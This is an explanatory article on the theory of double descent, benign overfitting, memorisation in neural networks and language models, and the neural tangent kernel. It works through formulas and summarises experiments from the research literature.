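The true coefficients come through intact, so all the error is due to noise. Its expected size is s² Σᵢ 1/dᵢ², where the dᵢ are the singular values of X, the factors by which X stretches or shrinks its principal directions. A random matrix that is nearly square almost always has a direction that it shrinks nearly to nothing. Fitting the data means undoing that shrinkage, which magnifies any noise in that direction. For normally distributed features, the expected error is exactly s²p/(n − p − 1). As n and p grow together, this approaches

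s² g/(1 − g) for g < 1

Above the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The noise calculation is the same with n and p exchanged, which gives s²n/(p − n − 1) and, in the limit,

s²/(g − 1) for g > 1

The error now has a second source, called bias. The minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it can recover only the part of β that lies in the n-dimensional subspace they span. With isotropic features, that subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, so on average it contains a fraction n/p = 1/g of β's squared length. The missing part adds r²(1 − 1/g) to the error. The table uses s² = 1 and r² = 5.

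| Parameters per example, g | Noise term | Bias term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.45 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 3.75 | 4.08 |

This model accounts for the peak but not for the success of very large models. Past the threshold, the error never falls below about 3.47, and it climbs towards 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero, as g grows. Hastie and colleagues get a better second descent by changing the data so that every feature is a noisy reading of a few hidden variables. Each extra feature then adds information about those variables, so the error keeps falling. The advantage of size therefore depends on how the data are structured, as do the conditions under which fitted noise is harmless.

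In linear regression, gradient descent finds the minimum-norm exact fit without an explicit penalty on the norm, provided the coefficients start at zero. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the coefficients, so they stay in the subspace that those inputs span, and the only exact fit in that subspace is the one with minimum norm. The result also holds for neural networks that behave like linear regression on fixed features, as some very wide ones do. For other networks, it is much less clear which exact fit training reaches.

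Norm also predicts test error poorly when the features change. Zhang's team fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method and got a test error of 1.2% and a norm of about 220. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, which pick out local edges and textures, the test error fell to 0.6% even though the norm rose to 390.

As with the temperature dial, a model that fits its training data exactly can still receive inputs outside the convex hull of that data. At g = 4, on average three quarters of a new input's squared length lies in directions in which no training input has any component, so the new input is outside the hull. The formulas still hold because they require only that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

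### Long training and memorisation

When trained on real labels, the small Inception network fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and still classified 86% of new ones correctly, or 89% when its training images were randomly cropped. Chollet's warning that long training ends in memorisation without generalisation is therefore wrong for real labels, though it holds for random ones.

Stopping before a network fits its training data exactly often gives slightly better test accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a larger network, Inception v3, on ImageNet without regularisation, its test accuracy reached 63.2% and then fell to 59.8% by the end of training, when it classified 99.5% of the training images correctly. The final test accuracy was still about 600 times that of guessing among a thousand classes.

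The recovery that Nakkiran's team saw is largely a feature of noisy data, so more training won't necessarily fix an overfitted network. In tests with up to 10% random labels, *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found no second descent over training time at any network width when fewer than about 2.5% of the labels were random.

Chollet's wider argument can still hold after this correction, because it depends on the trained network following the data closely between examples, and a network can do that while passing exactly through the examples. Double descent is also not evidence against the claimed limit on reasoning, because these experiments measured in-distribution generalisation and the papers contain no conclusions about unfamiliar kinds of problem.

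### Disputes over what double descent means

One objection is that the peak appears only when training is done badly. Ridge regression, a standard form of regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. In the isotropic example above, the best choice of penalty reduces the five errors to 0.74, 1.59, 1.98, 3.11 and 4.00 and removes the peak. Early stopping has a similar effect in deep networks. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short summary of Nakkiran's work, describes the pattern as occurring without early stopping or regularisation. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found that ResNets on CIFAR-100 showed a peak across model sizes even with the best possible stopping time.

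Belkin's team accepts that regularisation can hide the peak and suggests this is one reason statisticians had overlooked it. The objection is valid for the peak, but it doesn't affect the more important finding that models well past the threshold can fit exactly and predict well. In the isotropic example, ridge regression still beats exact fitting at g = 4, but only slightly, with an error of 4.00 compared with 4.08. For the data with a few hidden variables, Hastie and colleagues found that the best penalty shrinks to zero when the model is large enough.

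In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object to using the raw number of parameters as the horizontal axis. In Belkin's experiment with random Fourier features, each added feature gives the model one more coefficient to fit until the number of features reaches n, the number of training examples. Beyond that threshold, the data still determine only n coefficients. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to compressing the features into n combinations, without using the labels, and then running ordinary regression on those combinations. Features beyond the nth improve the combinations but do not make the fitted model more complex.

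The experiment therefore changed one variable up to the threshold and a different one after it. When Curth's team varied each separately, test error traced a U for the first and fell steadily for the second. By choosing when to switch between them, the team could move the peak, remove it or produce several. Belkin's decision-tree experiment had the same flaw, since it first enlarged a single tree and then averaged more and more trees.

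They propose counting effective parameters instead. Every model in their study predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, and its number of effective parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. A model that averages the k nearest neighbours has n/k effective parameters. In the isotropic regression above, the measure equals n times the noise term when s² = 1. With 1,000 examples, 500 features give 1,000 effective parameters, while 4,000 features give only 333. Plotted against this measure, the test errors in Belkin's experiments form U-shaped curves again.

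This account is convincing for the linear and tree models, and it removes the apparent conflict with classical statistics. Exact fit is still compatible with good prediction, as Curth and colleagues accept. It is an open question whether the same explanation works for deep networks, which they leave aside.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these phenomena are neither new nor unique to neural networks. Physicists described double descent in simple models as early as 1989. A degree-150 polynomial whose higher-order terms are penalized more heavily can fit pure noise exactly and still find a simple curve in structured data. Gaussian processes, which are related to kernel regression, reproduce the results of Zhang's experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. These models are all very flexible but are biased toward simple solutions.

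Wilson also rejects the claim that learning theory had no explanation for Zhang's results. An older type of bound considers the particular function that training finds, instead of everything the model could represent:

test error ≤ training error + √[ (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Here P(h) is a weight given to the function h before anyone sees the data, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If simpler functions get larger weights, the second term is roughly √(C log 2 / 2n) for a function that compresses to C bits. A set of 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that fits them all cannot compress to less than that. This puts the second term above 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A network that fitted the true labels and compressed to 10,000 bits would be guaranteed a test error of at most about 26%. Wilson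 cites an actual bound of 16.6% on the test error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters.

Such bounds can certify that a trained network will generalise, but they do not explain why training finds compressible functions, which Wilson considers an open question. One suggestion is that simple solutions take up far more of the parameter space in large networks, so almost any search would find one. Wilson's main point still matters for the popular argument about interpolation, because if linear regression and random forests also show double descent, then double descent is not evidence of a strength or limit specific to deep learning.

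### Which models fit their data exactly

Networks trained on small image collections such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 often fit their training data exactly. It is less clear whether networks trained on ImageNet do. Belkin and colleagues point out that with about a million examples and a thousand classes, the threshold for an exact fit would be around a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had. They conclude that the classical U-shaped curve is the better guide to those networks.

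Yet Inception v3, with only about 24 million parameters, reached 99.5% training accuracy on ImageNet's true labels and 95.2% on random ones. This is compatible with Belkin's count, which applies to matching a thousand output numbers per image, because accuracy requires only that the labelled class score highest. Random labels for all of ImageNet contain about 13 million bits, which 24 million parameters can plausibly store. But a network that can fit its training data exactly need not do so in ordinary use. With the usual regularisation, Inception v3 classified 92.2% of its training images and 77.8% of the test images correctly. The version that came closest to an exact fit did far worse on the test images.

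Large language models are much further from exact fit. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and fitting its training text exactly would mean giving nearly 100% probability to every token that actually came next. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised capacity only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter on average.

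Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. If a perfect knowledge of language and the world still left one bit of uncertainty about each token, fitting the text exactly would require about 500 times the model's capacity. The rate of 3.6 bits comes from models with at most about 20 million parameters and may not hold at 8 billion, but even if all 32 bits of every parameter stored text, the model would fall short by a factor of nearly 60.

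The way language models train also makes exact fit less likely. Nakkiran's image networks trained on each image up to 4,000 times, and Zhang's networks began to fit random labels only after several passes through the data. When a language model trains on most of its text about once, each passage makes one small adjustment to the model, which later passages can partly undo. The model's error on a passage it is training on for the first time is effectively a test error. Exact fit is also impossible in principle for some contexts, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents.

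Morris's team observed double descent in language models by varying the amount of training text. Test error was worst when the information in the dataset roughly matched the model's capacity, and it fell quickly once there was more text than the model could memorise. Today's large models are trained on far more text than they can memorise. Theorems about exact fit therefore do not describe how they learn from most of that text, and an argument about the limits of language models cannot rest on those theorems. Later stages of training, which can involve much smaller datasets and repeated passes, may be different.

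Language models memorise some passages word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested GPT-Neo models on excerpts from their training data. The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the test excerpts correctly, compared with about 6% for a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on other data. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. These percentages apply to a chosen set of excerpts, not to all the training data. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from the training text and made the dataset large enough, their models completed training passages hardly more often than passages that were not in the training data.

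## When fitting noise exactly does little harm

A model can fit a wrong label exactly and still predict well if the effect of that label fades quickly with distance. Suppose the model predicts a weighted average of all the training labels, with weights of 1/(distance)^d, where d is the number of input dimensions. At a training input, the distance is zero and the weight is infinite, so the prediction equals that example's label, even if the label is wrong. A short distance away, the other examples outweigh it. The result is a smooth curve with a narrow spike at each wrong label. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) uses a method of this kind to illustrate benign overfitting, which means fitting noisy training labels exactly while test error stays close to the best possible.

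A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, also fits its training data exactly. But each mislabelled example decides the prediction for every new input that is closer to it than to any other example. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes storing noise from expressing it. Both methods store every wrong label, but only the nearest-neighbour classifier expresses them all in its predictions for new inputs.

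### The theorem for linear regression

With many input features, a model can also spread the noise thinly over a large number of unimportant directions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this succeeds for the minimum-norm solution. As in the derivation of the double descent peak, the labels are y = xᵀβ + ε, with noise of variance s², but now the inputs can vary more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions of the data, which are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. The theorem uses two measures of how many directions remain after setting aside the k strongest:

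r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

Both formulas give effective ranks. They equal the number of remaining directions when those directions all have equal variance, and are close to 1 when one direction has nearly all of their variance.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where n is the number of training examples and b is a constant greater than 1. This divides the directions into k* strong ones and a large collection of weak ones. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the noise adds an error of about

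s² ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} )

to that of the best linear predictor. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds of this form, which differ by constant factors. If k* is not small compared with n, the added error is at least a fixed fraction of s².

The term k*/n is the ordinary error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The term n/R comes from the weak directions, whose total variance is T. There are so many of them that the weak parts of any two training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about T. The model can therefore fit the noise εᵢ in one label by adding εᵢxᵢ/T to its coefficients, where xᵢ is the weak part of that example's input, and this hardly affects its output on the other examples. For a new input with weak part x, the prediction changes by εᵢ(xᵢ·x)/T. The average square of that change is s²Σλᵢ²/T², or s²/R, and n examples together contribute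 s²n/R.

The fit must also preserve the signal. When n is larger than r₀, the theorem bounds the error from lost signal by a multiple of ‖β‖²λ₁√(r₀/n), so r₀ has to be small compared with n.

Fitting noise exactly does little harm, for example, with 1,000 examples whose inputs have ten directions of variance 1 and a million of variance 0.00001. The weak directions have a total variance of 10. For k below 10, r_k is at most 20, but r₁₀ is a million, so k* = 10 and R₁₀ is also a million. Fitting the noise adds about s²(0.010 + 0.001) to the error, or roughly 1% of the noise variance. Since r₀ is 20, far below the number of examples, the fit recovers a signal in the ten strong directions almost fully. The weak directions act like a mild ridge penalty that shrinks the signal's coefficients by about 1%. If the number of weak directions grows as n² while their total variance stays at 10, the added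 error tends to zero as n increases.

Fitting noise exactly does harm when the spectrum is λᵢ = 1/i². The total variance is about 1.64, so r₀ is small and the signal is safe. But the variances after the k-th add up to about 1/(k + ½), and the next one is 1/(k + 1)², so r_k is only slightly larger than k. It reaches bn only when k is about bn, which is more than the number of examples. No cutoff in the list leaves directions that are both weak enough and numerous enough to absorb the noise, so the added error never falls below a fixed fraction of s², however much data there is.

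The isotropic model from the discussion of double descent fails for the opposite reason when it has many more parameters than examples. In that case r₀ is far larger than n, so the model loses most of the signal. Benign overfitting needs a few strong directions for the signal and a great many weak ones for the noise.

This balance is rare when the number of dimensions is infinite and the spectrum stays the same as n grows. Among spectra of the form λᵢ = i^(−α) ln^(−c)(i + 1), only those with α = 1 and c > 1 achieve it. The balance is much easier to achieve in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than n. There, even variances that fall off exponentially are enough if every direction also has a small amount of independent noise. Bartlett and colleagues therefore regard a very large but finite dimension as the typical setting for benign overfitting.

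The theorem assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Fitting the noise does little harm because new inputs hardly vary in the directions the model uses to fit it, so an input with a large component in those directions could get a very bad prediction. The theorem also requires the inputs to be a linear transformation of independent components. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this requirement excludes the features of very wide neural networks, even when those networks behave like linear regression.

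### Kernel machines with wrong labels

Experiments had already suggested that fitting the training data exactly could be nearly harmless in models much simpler than deep networks. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) used kernel regression to fit six real and two synthetic datasets. Stopping training early improved test accuracy slightly or not at all.

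One of the synthetic datasets had two overlapping classes in 50 dimensions, so even the best possible classifier would be wrong 15.9% of the time. The exact fit's accuracy stayed within 5% of that optimum, even with added label noise. In another experiment, up to 80% of the MNIST digits were given random labels. The test labels contained the same noise, so at the 80% level a classifier that recognised every digit would still have had an error of 72%, and guessing would have had an error of 90%. The kernel machines stayed close to the optimum across the range of noise levels and did much better than guessing even at 80%.

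These results are a problem for explanations that rely on the size, or norm, of the solution. Belkin's team proved that, if some label noise is unavoidable, the norm of an exact fit with a Gaussian kernel (one that decays exponentially with squared distance) grows at least as fast as exp(B n^(1/d)) for some constant B. Most bounds on test error for kernel methods grow with the norm, so they become useless as the dataset grows. In one experiment, adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold while the error stayed at the best possible level.

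How easily a kernel fits noise does not predict its test accuracy. The Laplace kernel took 4 passes through the data to fit the true MNIST labels and 7 to fit random ones. The Gaussian kernel took 20 passes for the true labels and 873 for random ones. Yet the two kernels had similar test accuracy, even when noise was added to the labels.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Near-optimal performance on one dataset doesn't show what happens as the dataset grows. Mallinar et al. classify learning methods by the error they approach as the number of training examples tends to infinity. A method is benign if its error approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if its error levels off above that, and catastrophic if its error grows without limit or, in classification, rises to that of random guessing.

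| Type | Kernel regression | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Any standard kernel with a fixed ridge penalty | Networks stopped early |
| Tempered | Laplace kernel, exact fit | Nearest neighbour; networks trained to exact fit |
| Catastrophic | Gaussian kernel, exact fit | Linear regression at the interpolation threshold |

The benign methods in this table do not fit noisy data exactly. Exact fitting can also be benign, as with the weighted average with spikes, but Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel that is benign without a ridge penalty when the number of dimensions is fixed.

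For kernels, the type depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. If they follow a power law, λᵢ = i^(−α) with α greater than 1, the test error approaches αs². Noise in the test labels, which no method can predict, accounts for s² of this, and the exact fit adds the other (α − 1)s². The failing spectrum above, with α = 2, raises the error from s² to 2s². Decay faster than any power law appears to be catastrophic, and slower decay benign.

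The Laplace kernel has α = 1 + 1/d for data on a d-dimensional manifold, so the added error is s²/d. This formula approximates the kernel's features as random and normally distributed, and it is not exact in low dimensions. With one input dimension, it gives an added error of s², but the Laplace kernel's fit then approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, for which the added error is two thirds of s².

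In Mallinar's experiments, neural networks trained to fit their data exactly fell into the tempered class. The team flipped some of the training labels in CIFAR-10, trained a type of ResNet to separate animals from vehicles, and tested it on correctly labelled images. Flipping more labels led to more test errors, and larger training sets did not eliminate the difference. In their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one percentage point of test error, roughly as it would for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, a small network trained on slightly noisy labels failed to learn it fully.

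ResNets trained on photographs of house numbers came close to benign behaviour when training was stopped at the best moment. A network usually learns the general pattern before it fits wrong labels, so one stopped early has fitted less of the noise. Theory has begun to reproduce the tempered outcome as well. In *Deep lifts* (2026), the guaranteed error for networks that fit corrupted labels levels off at a value proportional to the share of those labels.

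"Benign overfitting" is therefore too generous a term for ordinary image networks trained on noisy labels. These networks perform far better than the textbook warning about exact fit suggests, but wrong labels still do lasting damage.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

In one dimension, a wrong label between two correct ones affects the whole interval around it. In many dimensions, there is far more room around each example, and a typical new input is not especially close to any of them. For example, the Laplace kernel's added error is s²/d, which is 10% of the noise variance in 10 dimensions and 1% in 100. Here d is the dimension of the manifold, not the number of pixels. If CIFAR-10 has 13 to 26 dimensions, as Pope and colleagues estimated, the added error would be between 4% and 8% of the noise variance.

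High dimension can also delay the harm from fitting noise. The Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically as the number of examples approaches infinity, yet Belkin's team found that it worked about as well as the Laplace kernel. Simulations by Mallinar and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Raising the dimension reduced the Gaussian kernel's error and increased the number of examples at which that error began to climb. A method that eventually fails as data grows may therefore still perform well on every dataset people use.

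Many of the theorems require more input dimensions than real datasets have. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires the input dimension to be significantly larger than the number of examples. CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as input dimensions, and collecting more images would raise that ratio. A network's internal features could provide enough dimensions, but that would need a separate proof.

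The mechanism also fits poorly with the popular account of interpolation, in which networks succeed by filling gaps between neighbouring examples. In Bartlett's setting, a model predicts well at a new input because it has estimated a few strong directions from all the examples together, and nearby examples have no special role.

### Rare examples and the need to memorise

These results show that fitting every label can be harmless, but they do not explain why it would be useful. For the problems they cover, there is usually a method that does as well or better without fitting the labels exactly. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorising labels is necessary for the best accuracy when the data contain many rare kinds of example.

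Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few are common, and a long tail are rare. The learner isn't given their frequencies, and it often cannot predict a subpopulation's label without an example from it. Suppose a subpopulation appears once in a training set of n examples. It may be an oddity that will never come up again, or it may make up about 1/n of all data, in which case memorising its label will help with future examples. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner that ignores all such examples avoids the oddities but also loses the useful ones.

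For examples that appear once, the theorem states

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (number of them the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once in the training data. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, with the i-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. Getting them all wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the test error. With ten classes, one guess in ten would be right anyway, which leaves about 7 points. The lowest possible error in this example is about 15%, so the loss is substantial.

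The model assumes that test examples have correct labels and come from the same mixture as the training examples, with the same frequencies. It also assumes that a prediction on one member of a subpopulation carries over to the others. In an extended version, some training labels are wrong. When a subpopulation has only one training example, memorising its label still helps if that label is more likely to be right than any other, but the benefit shrinks as the difference in probability narrows. Memorising a wrong label in a common subpopulation can do harm, because the other examples show what the label should have been.

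Some indirect evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits the effect any single example can have on a model. Feldman cites a study in which such training reduced one type of model's accuracy on house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory more directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They defined the memorisation of a training example as how much including it in training raises the probability that the network labels it correctly. A value near 1 means the network gets the example right only if it has trained on it. The influence of a training example on a test example is how much including the training example raises the probability that the network labels the test example correctly.

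Retraining a network after removing each image in turn would take millions of runs. The experiment instead used 2,000 networks trained on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, with a random 70% of the training images for each network. This made it possible to compare, for any image, the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Some of the memorised images had wrong labels, but others were unusual images with correct labels.

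They then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images influenced by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

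Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered accuracy on the matching test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that drop came from the matching images. This fits the theory's prediction that each memorised image helps with a few similar test images and has little effect on the rest.

Some of this benefit comes from the way people assembled the datasets. Feldman and Zhang found that influences above 0.4 almost always involved pairs of near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs usually showed similar but separate scenes. The results therefore support the theory, although it accounts for only a few percentage points of accuracy on these datasets.

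Unlike Bartlett's theorem, this evidence supports Chollet's claim that networks rely on similar examples. It also suggests that a single example may be enough for a rare subpopulation, whereas Chollet emphasises dense coverage. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

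### Learning a rule and its exceptions

In Feldman's theory, memorising an example is useful because it helps with similar examples. Some facts, such as the past tense of "go", are worth remembering for their own sake. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse a learner that has to infer a rule and memorise such facts. Each input is a random point in d dimensions. With probability 1 − q, its label follows the rule, which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the input's coordinates. With probability q, its label is a coin flip, which represents a fact that no rule predicts. The training data do not mark which labels follow the rule.

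Farné's team measure two errors. Test error is the share of new inputs on which the model disagrees with the rule, so the test contains no new exceptions. Recall error is the share of the random training labels that the model fails to reproduce. Because the team measure recall on the training inputs themselves, it does not show whether a model could retrieve a fact when a question is worded differently.

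A linear model cannot do well on both measures. A kernel can, because it has a part for each. In many dimensions, two random inputs are almost perpendicular, so a kernel K(ρ) that depends only on the angle between inputs (ρ is the cosine) needs to distinguish only two situations: different inputs, with ρ near 0, and an input compared with itself, with ρ = 1. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

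a = K′(0) and b = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The kernel's linear part, with strength a, learns the rule. Each input also has an extra similarity b only with itself. This is the spike again, and it lets the model fit any label at a training input but contributes almost nothing elsewhere. At new inputs, the exact fit behaves like a linear model with a ridge penalty of b/a.

The best ratio for kernel regression with squared loss is

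b/a = π / (2(1 − q)²) − 1

or about 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts. With about 2.2 examples per dimension, this kernel reproduces every fact and has a test error of 20.8%, the lowest that any kernel in the family can reach with any ridge penalty. The lowest error that any method could achieve is 20.1%. If b/a is smaller, the model needs an extra ridge penalty to learn the rule as well, and that makes it forget some of the facts. If b/a is larger, it remembers all the facts but learns the rule less accurately.

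For a fixed share of facts, the kernel's test error falls more slowly than the optimal error as the data grow, at a rate of 1/√(n/d) rather than 1/(n/d). Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can match the faster rate while still memorizing the facts.

They also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, with cats and dogs as the rule and randomly labelled cars as the facts. Of the 6,144 training images, 1,228 were cars, and the test images were all cats and dogs. They trained convolutional networks, froze the internal features and refitted only the final layer with different ridge penalties. With random, untrained features, the final layer with the lowest test error gave many of the cars the wrong label. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the final layer with the lowest test error still gave every car its assigned label. The theory assumes fixed features,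 so it cannot explain how training produced such useful ones.

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) followed networks through training on a similar task with 7,000 images, 20% of them randomly labelled cars. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had fitted every car, so stopping early would not have helped. The same pattern appeared when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead.

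This is hard to reconcile with Mallinar's finding that early stopping greatly reduces the damage from wrong labels. The size of the training set may explain part of the difference. Mallinar's classification concerns the error that remains as data become plentiful. With only 7,000 images, a network makes many mistakes because it has seen too few cats and dogs, and those mistakes could outweigh the harm from fitting the random labels. Neither study varied both the amount of data and the depth of the network widely enough to settle the question.

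## The neural tangent kernel

Most theorems about double descent and benign overfitting concern linear models with fixed features. They do not apply directly to neural networks, whose features change during training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that this difference disappears as a network's layers become infinitely wide, because training it by gradient descent becomes equivalent to kernel regression. The kernel depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the spread of its random starting weights. In this limit, the network's prediction for a new input, averaged over random starts, is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples.

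### How one training step affects other inputs

Suppose a network with parameters θ outputs f(z) for a training input z whose correct output is y. Take half the squared error, ½(f(z) − y)², as the loss. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the parameters by

Δθ = η (y − f(z)) ∇f(z)

where ∇f(z) lists how fast the output at z would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Because the network uses the same parameters for every input, this step also changes its output at any other input x. For a small step, the change is about ∇f(x)·Δθ, or

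Δf(x) ≈ η (y − f(z)) ∇f(x)·∇f(z)

The last factor is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

Θ(x, z) = ∇f(x)·∇f(z) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) (∂f(z)/∂θ_p)

The kernel is large when the outputs at x and z depend on the same parameters in the same way. A training step that raises the output for one photograph of a truck also raises the output for every photograph that has a positive kernel value with the first. The step has almost no effect on photographs whose kernel value with the first is near zero.

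With n training examples the effects add up. If the steps are very small, training is almost continuous, and the output at x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where t is the number of steps multiplied by η. Each example contributes in proportion to its own remaining error and its similarity to x. For the training inputs themselves, this becomes

du/dt = K (y − u)

where u is the list of current predictions, y is the list of labels and K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs.

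These equations hold for networks of any width, but they are hard to use. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the derivation takes only three lines, yet the kernel looks "hopeless to work with" because it is a sum over as many as trillions of parameters, its initial value is random, and it changes with the parameters at every training step. A linear model f(x) = θ·x has none of these problems. Its gradient is x, so its kernel is x·z throughout training. Very wide networks are almost as simple.

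### Why the kernel stops changing in wide networks

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r max(0, w_r·x)

Each a_r is randomly set to +1 or −1 and stays fixed. The weights in each w_r start as random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and training adjusts them. Inputs have length 1. The factor 1/√m, which Jacot's team used, keeps the starting output at a moderate size, because m terms with random signs largely cancel and their sum grows only as √m.

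A neuron is active on an input if w_r·x is positive. The gradient of the output with respect to w_r is then a_r x/√m, and otherwise it is zero. The kernel is therefore

Θ(x, z) = (x·z) × (share of neurons active on both x and z)

At the start of training, this share is an average over m random neurons, so when m is large, it is close to (π − φ)/(2π) for nearly every random start. Here φ is the angle between x and z in radians.

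During training, each w_r moves a distance proportional to 1/√m, because its gradient scales as 1/√m. The effect of this movement on the output includes another factor of 1/√m, so each neuron changes the output by about 1/m. Unlike the starting terms, these changes do not cancel. The sign a_r appears in both the weight's movement and its effect on the output, and a_r² = 1, so every active neuron moves the output in the direction that reduces the error. The m changes of size 1/m therefore add up to a change of order 1.

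The kernel changes only when neurons switch on or off. Suppose there are m = 10,000 neurons and each weight vector moves by 1/√m, or 0.01. A neuron can switch on or off for an input x only if w_r·x started within 0.01 of zero. Since w_r·x is initially normally distributed with variance 1, only about 0.8% of neurons meet this condition. With 100 neurons, the movement would be 0.1, and about 8% could switch. As width grows, the kernel changes less and less, while the output still changes enough to fit the labels.

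Jacot and colleagues proved the corresponding result for fully connected networks of any depth. Adding a layer changes the kernel according to

Θ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ᴸ⁾ Σ′⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ + Σ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾

Here Σ measures how similarly the added layer's inputs respond to x and z, and Σ′ does the same for the slopes of the nonlinear function. The second term comes from training the last layer, and the first comes from training all the layers below it. Lower layers therefore contribute to learning even though the activity of each of their neurons hardly changes. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinear function, which excludes ReLU, but Jacot's team considered the assumption a convenience and used ReLU in their experiments. After 200 training steps, the kernel of a four-layer network had visibly grown at a width of 500 but had hardly changed at a width of 10,000.

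Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, tested the theory on larger problems. They compared networks with a linear approximation,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the list of starting parameters. This is linear in the parameters but still nonlinear in the input. A residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10, behaved much like its linear approximation throughout training. In other tests, the gap between a network and its approximation shrank as the network became wider and grew with the size of the dataset.

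### The prediction at the end of training

With a fixed kernel, the training equation has an exact solution. If the network's output starts at zero everywhere, its prediction at time t is

f_t(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) y

where k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and the training inputs. The exponential term vanishes as training continues, which leaves

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

This is kernel regression with the NTK as its kernel, and it passes exactly through every training example.

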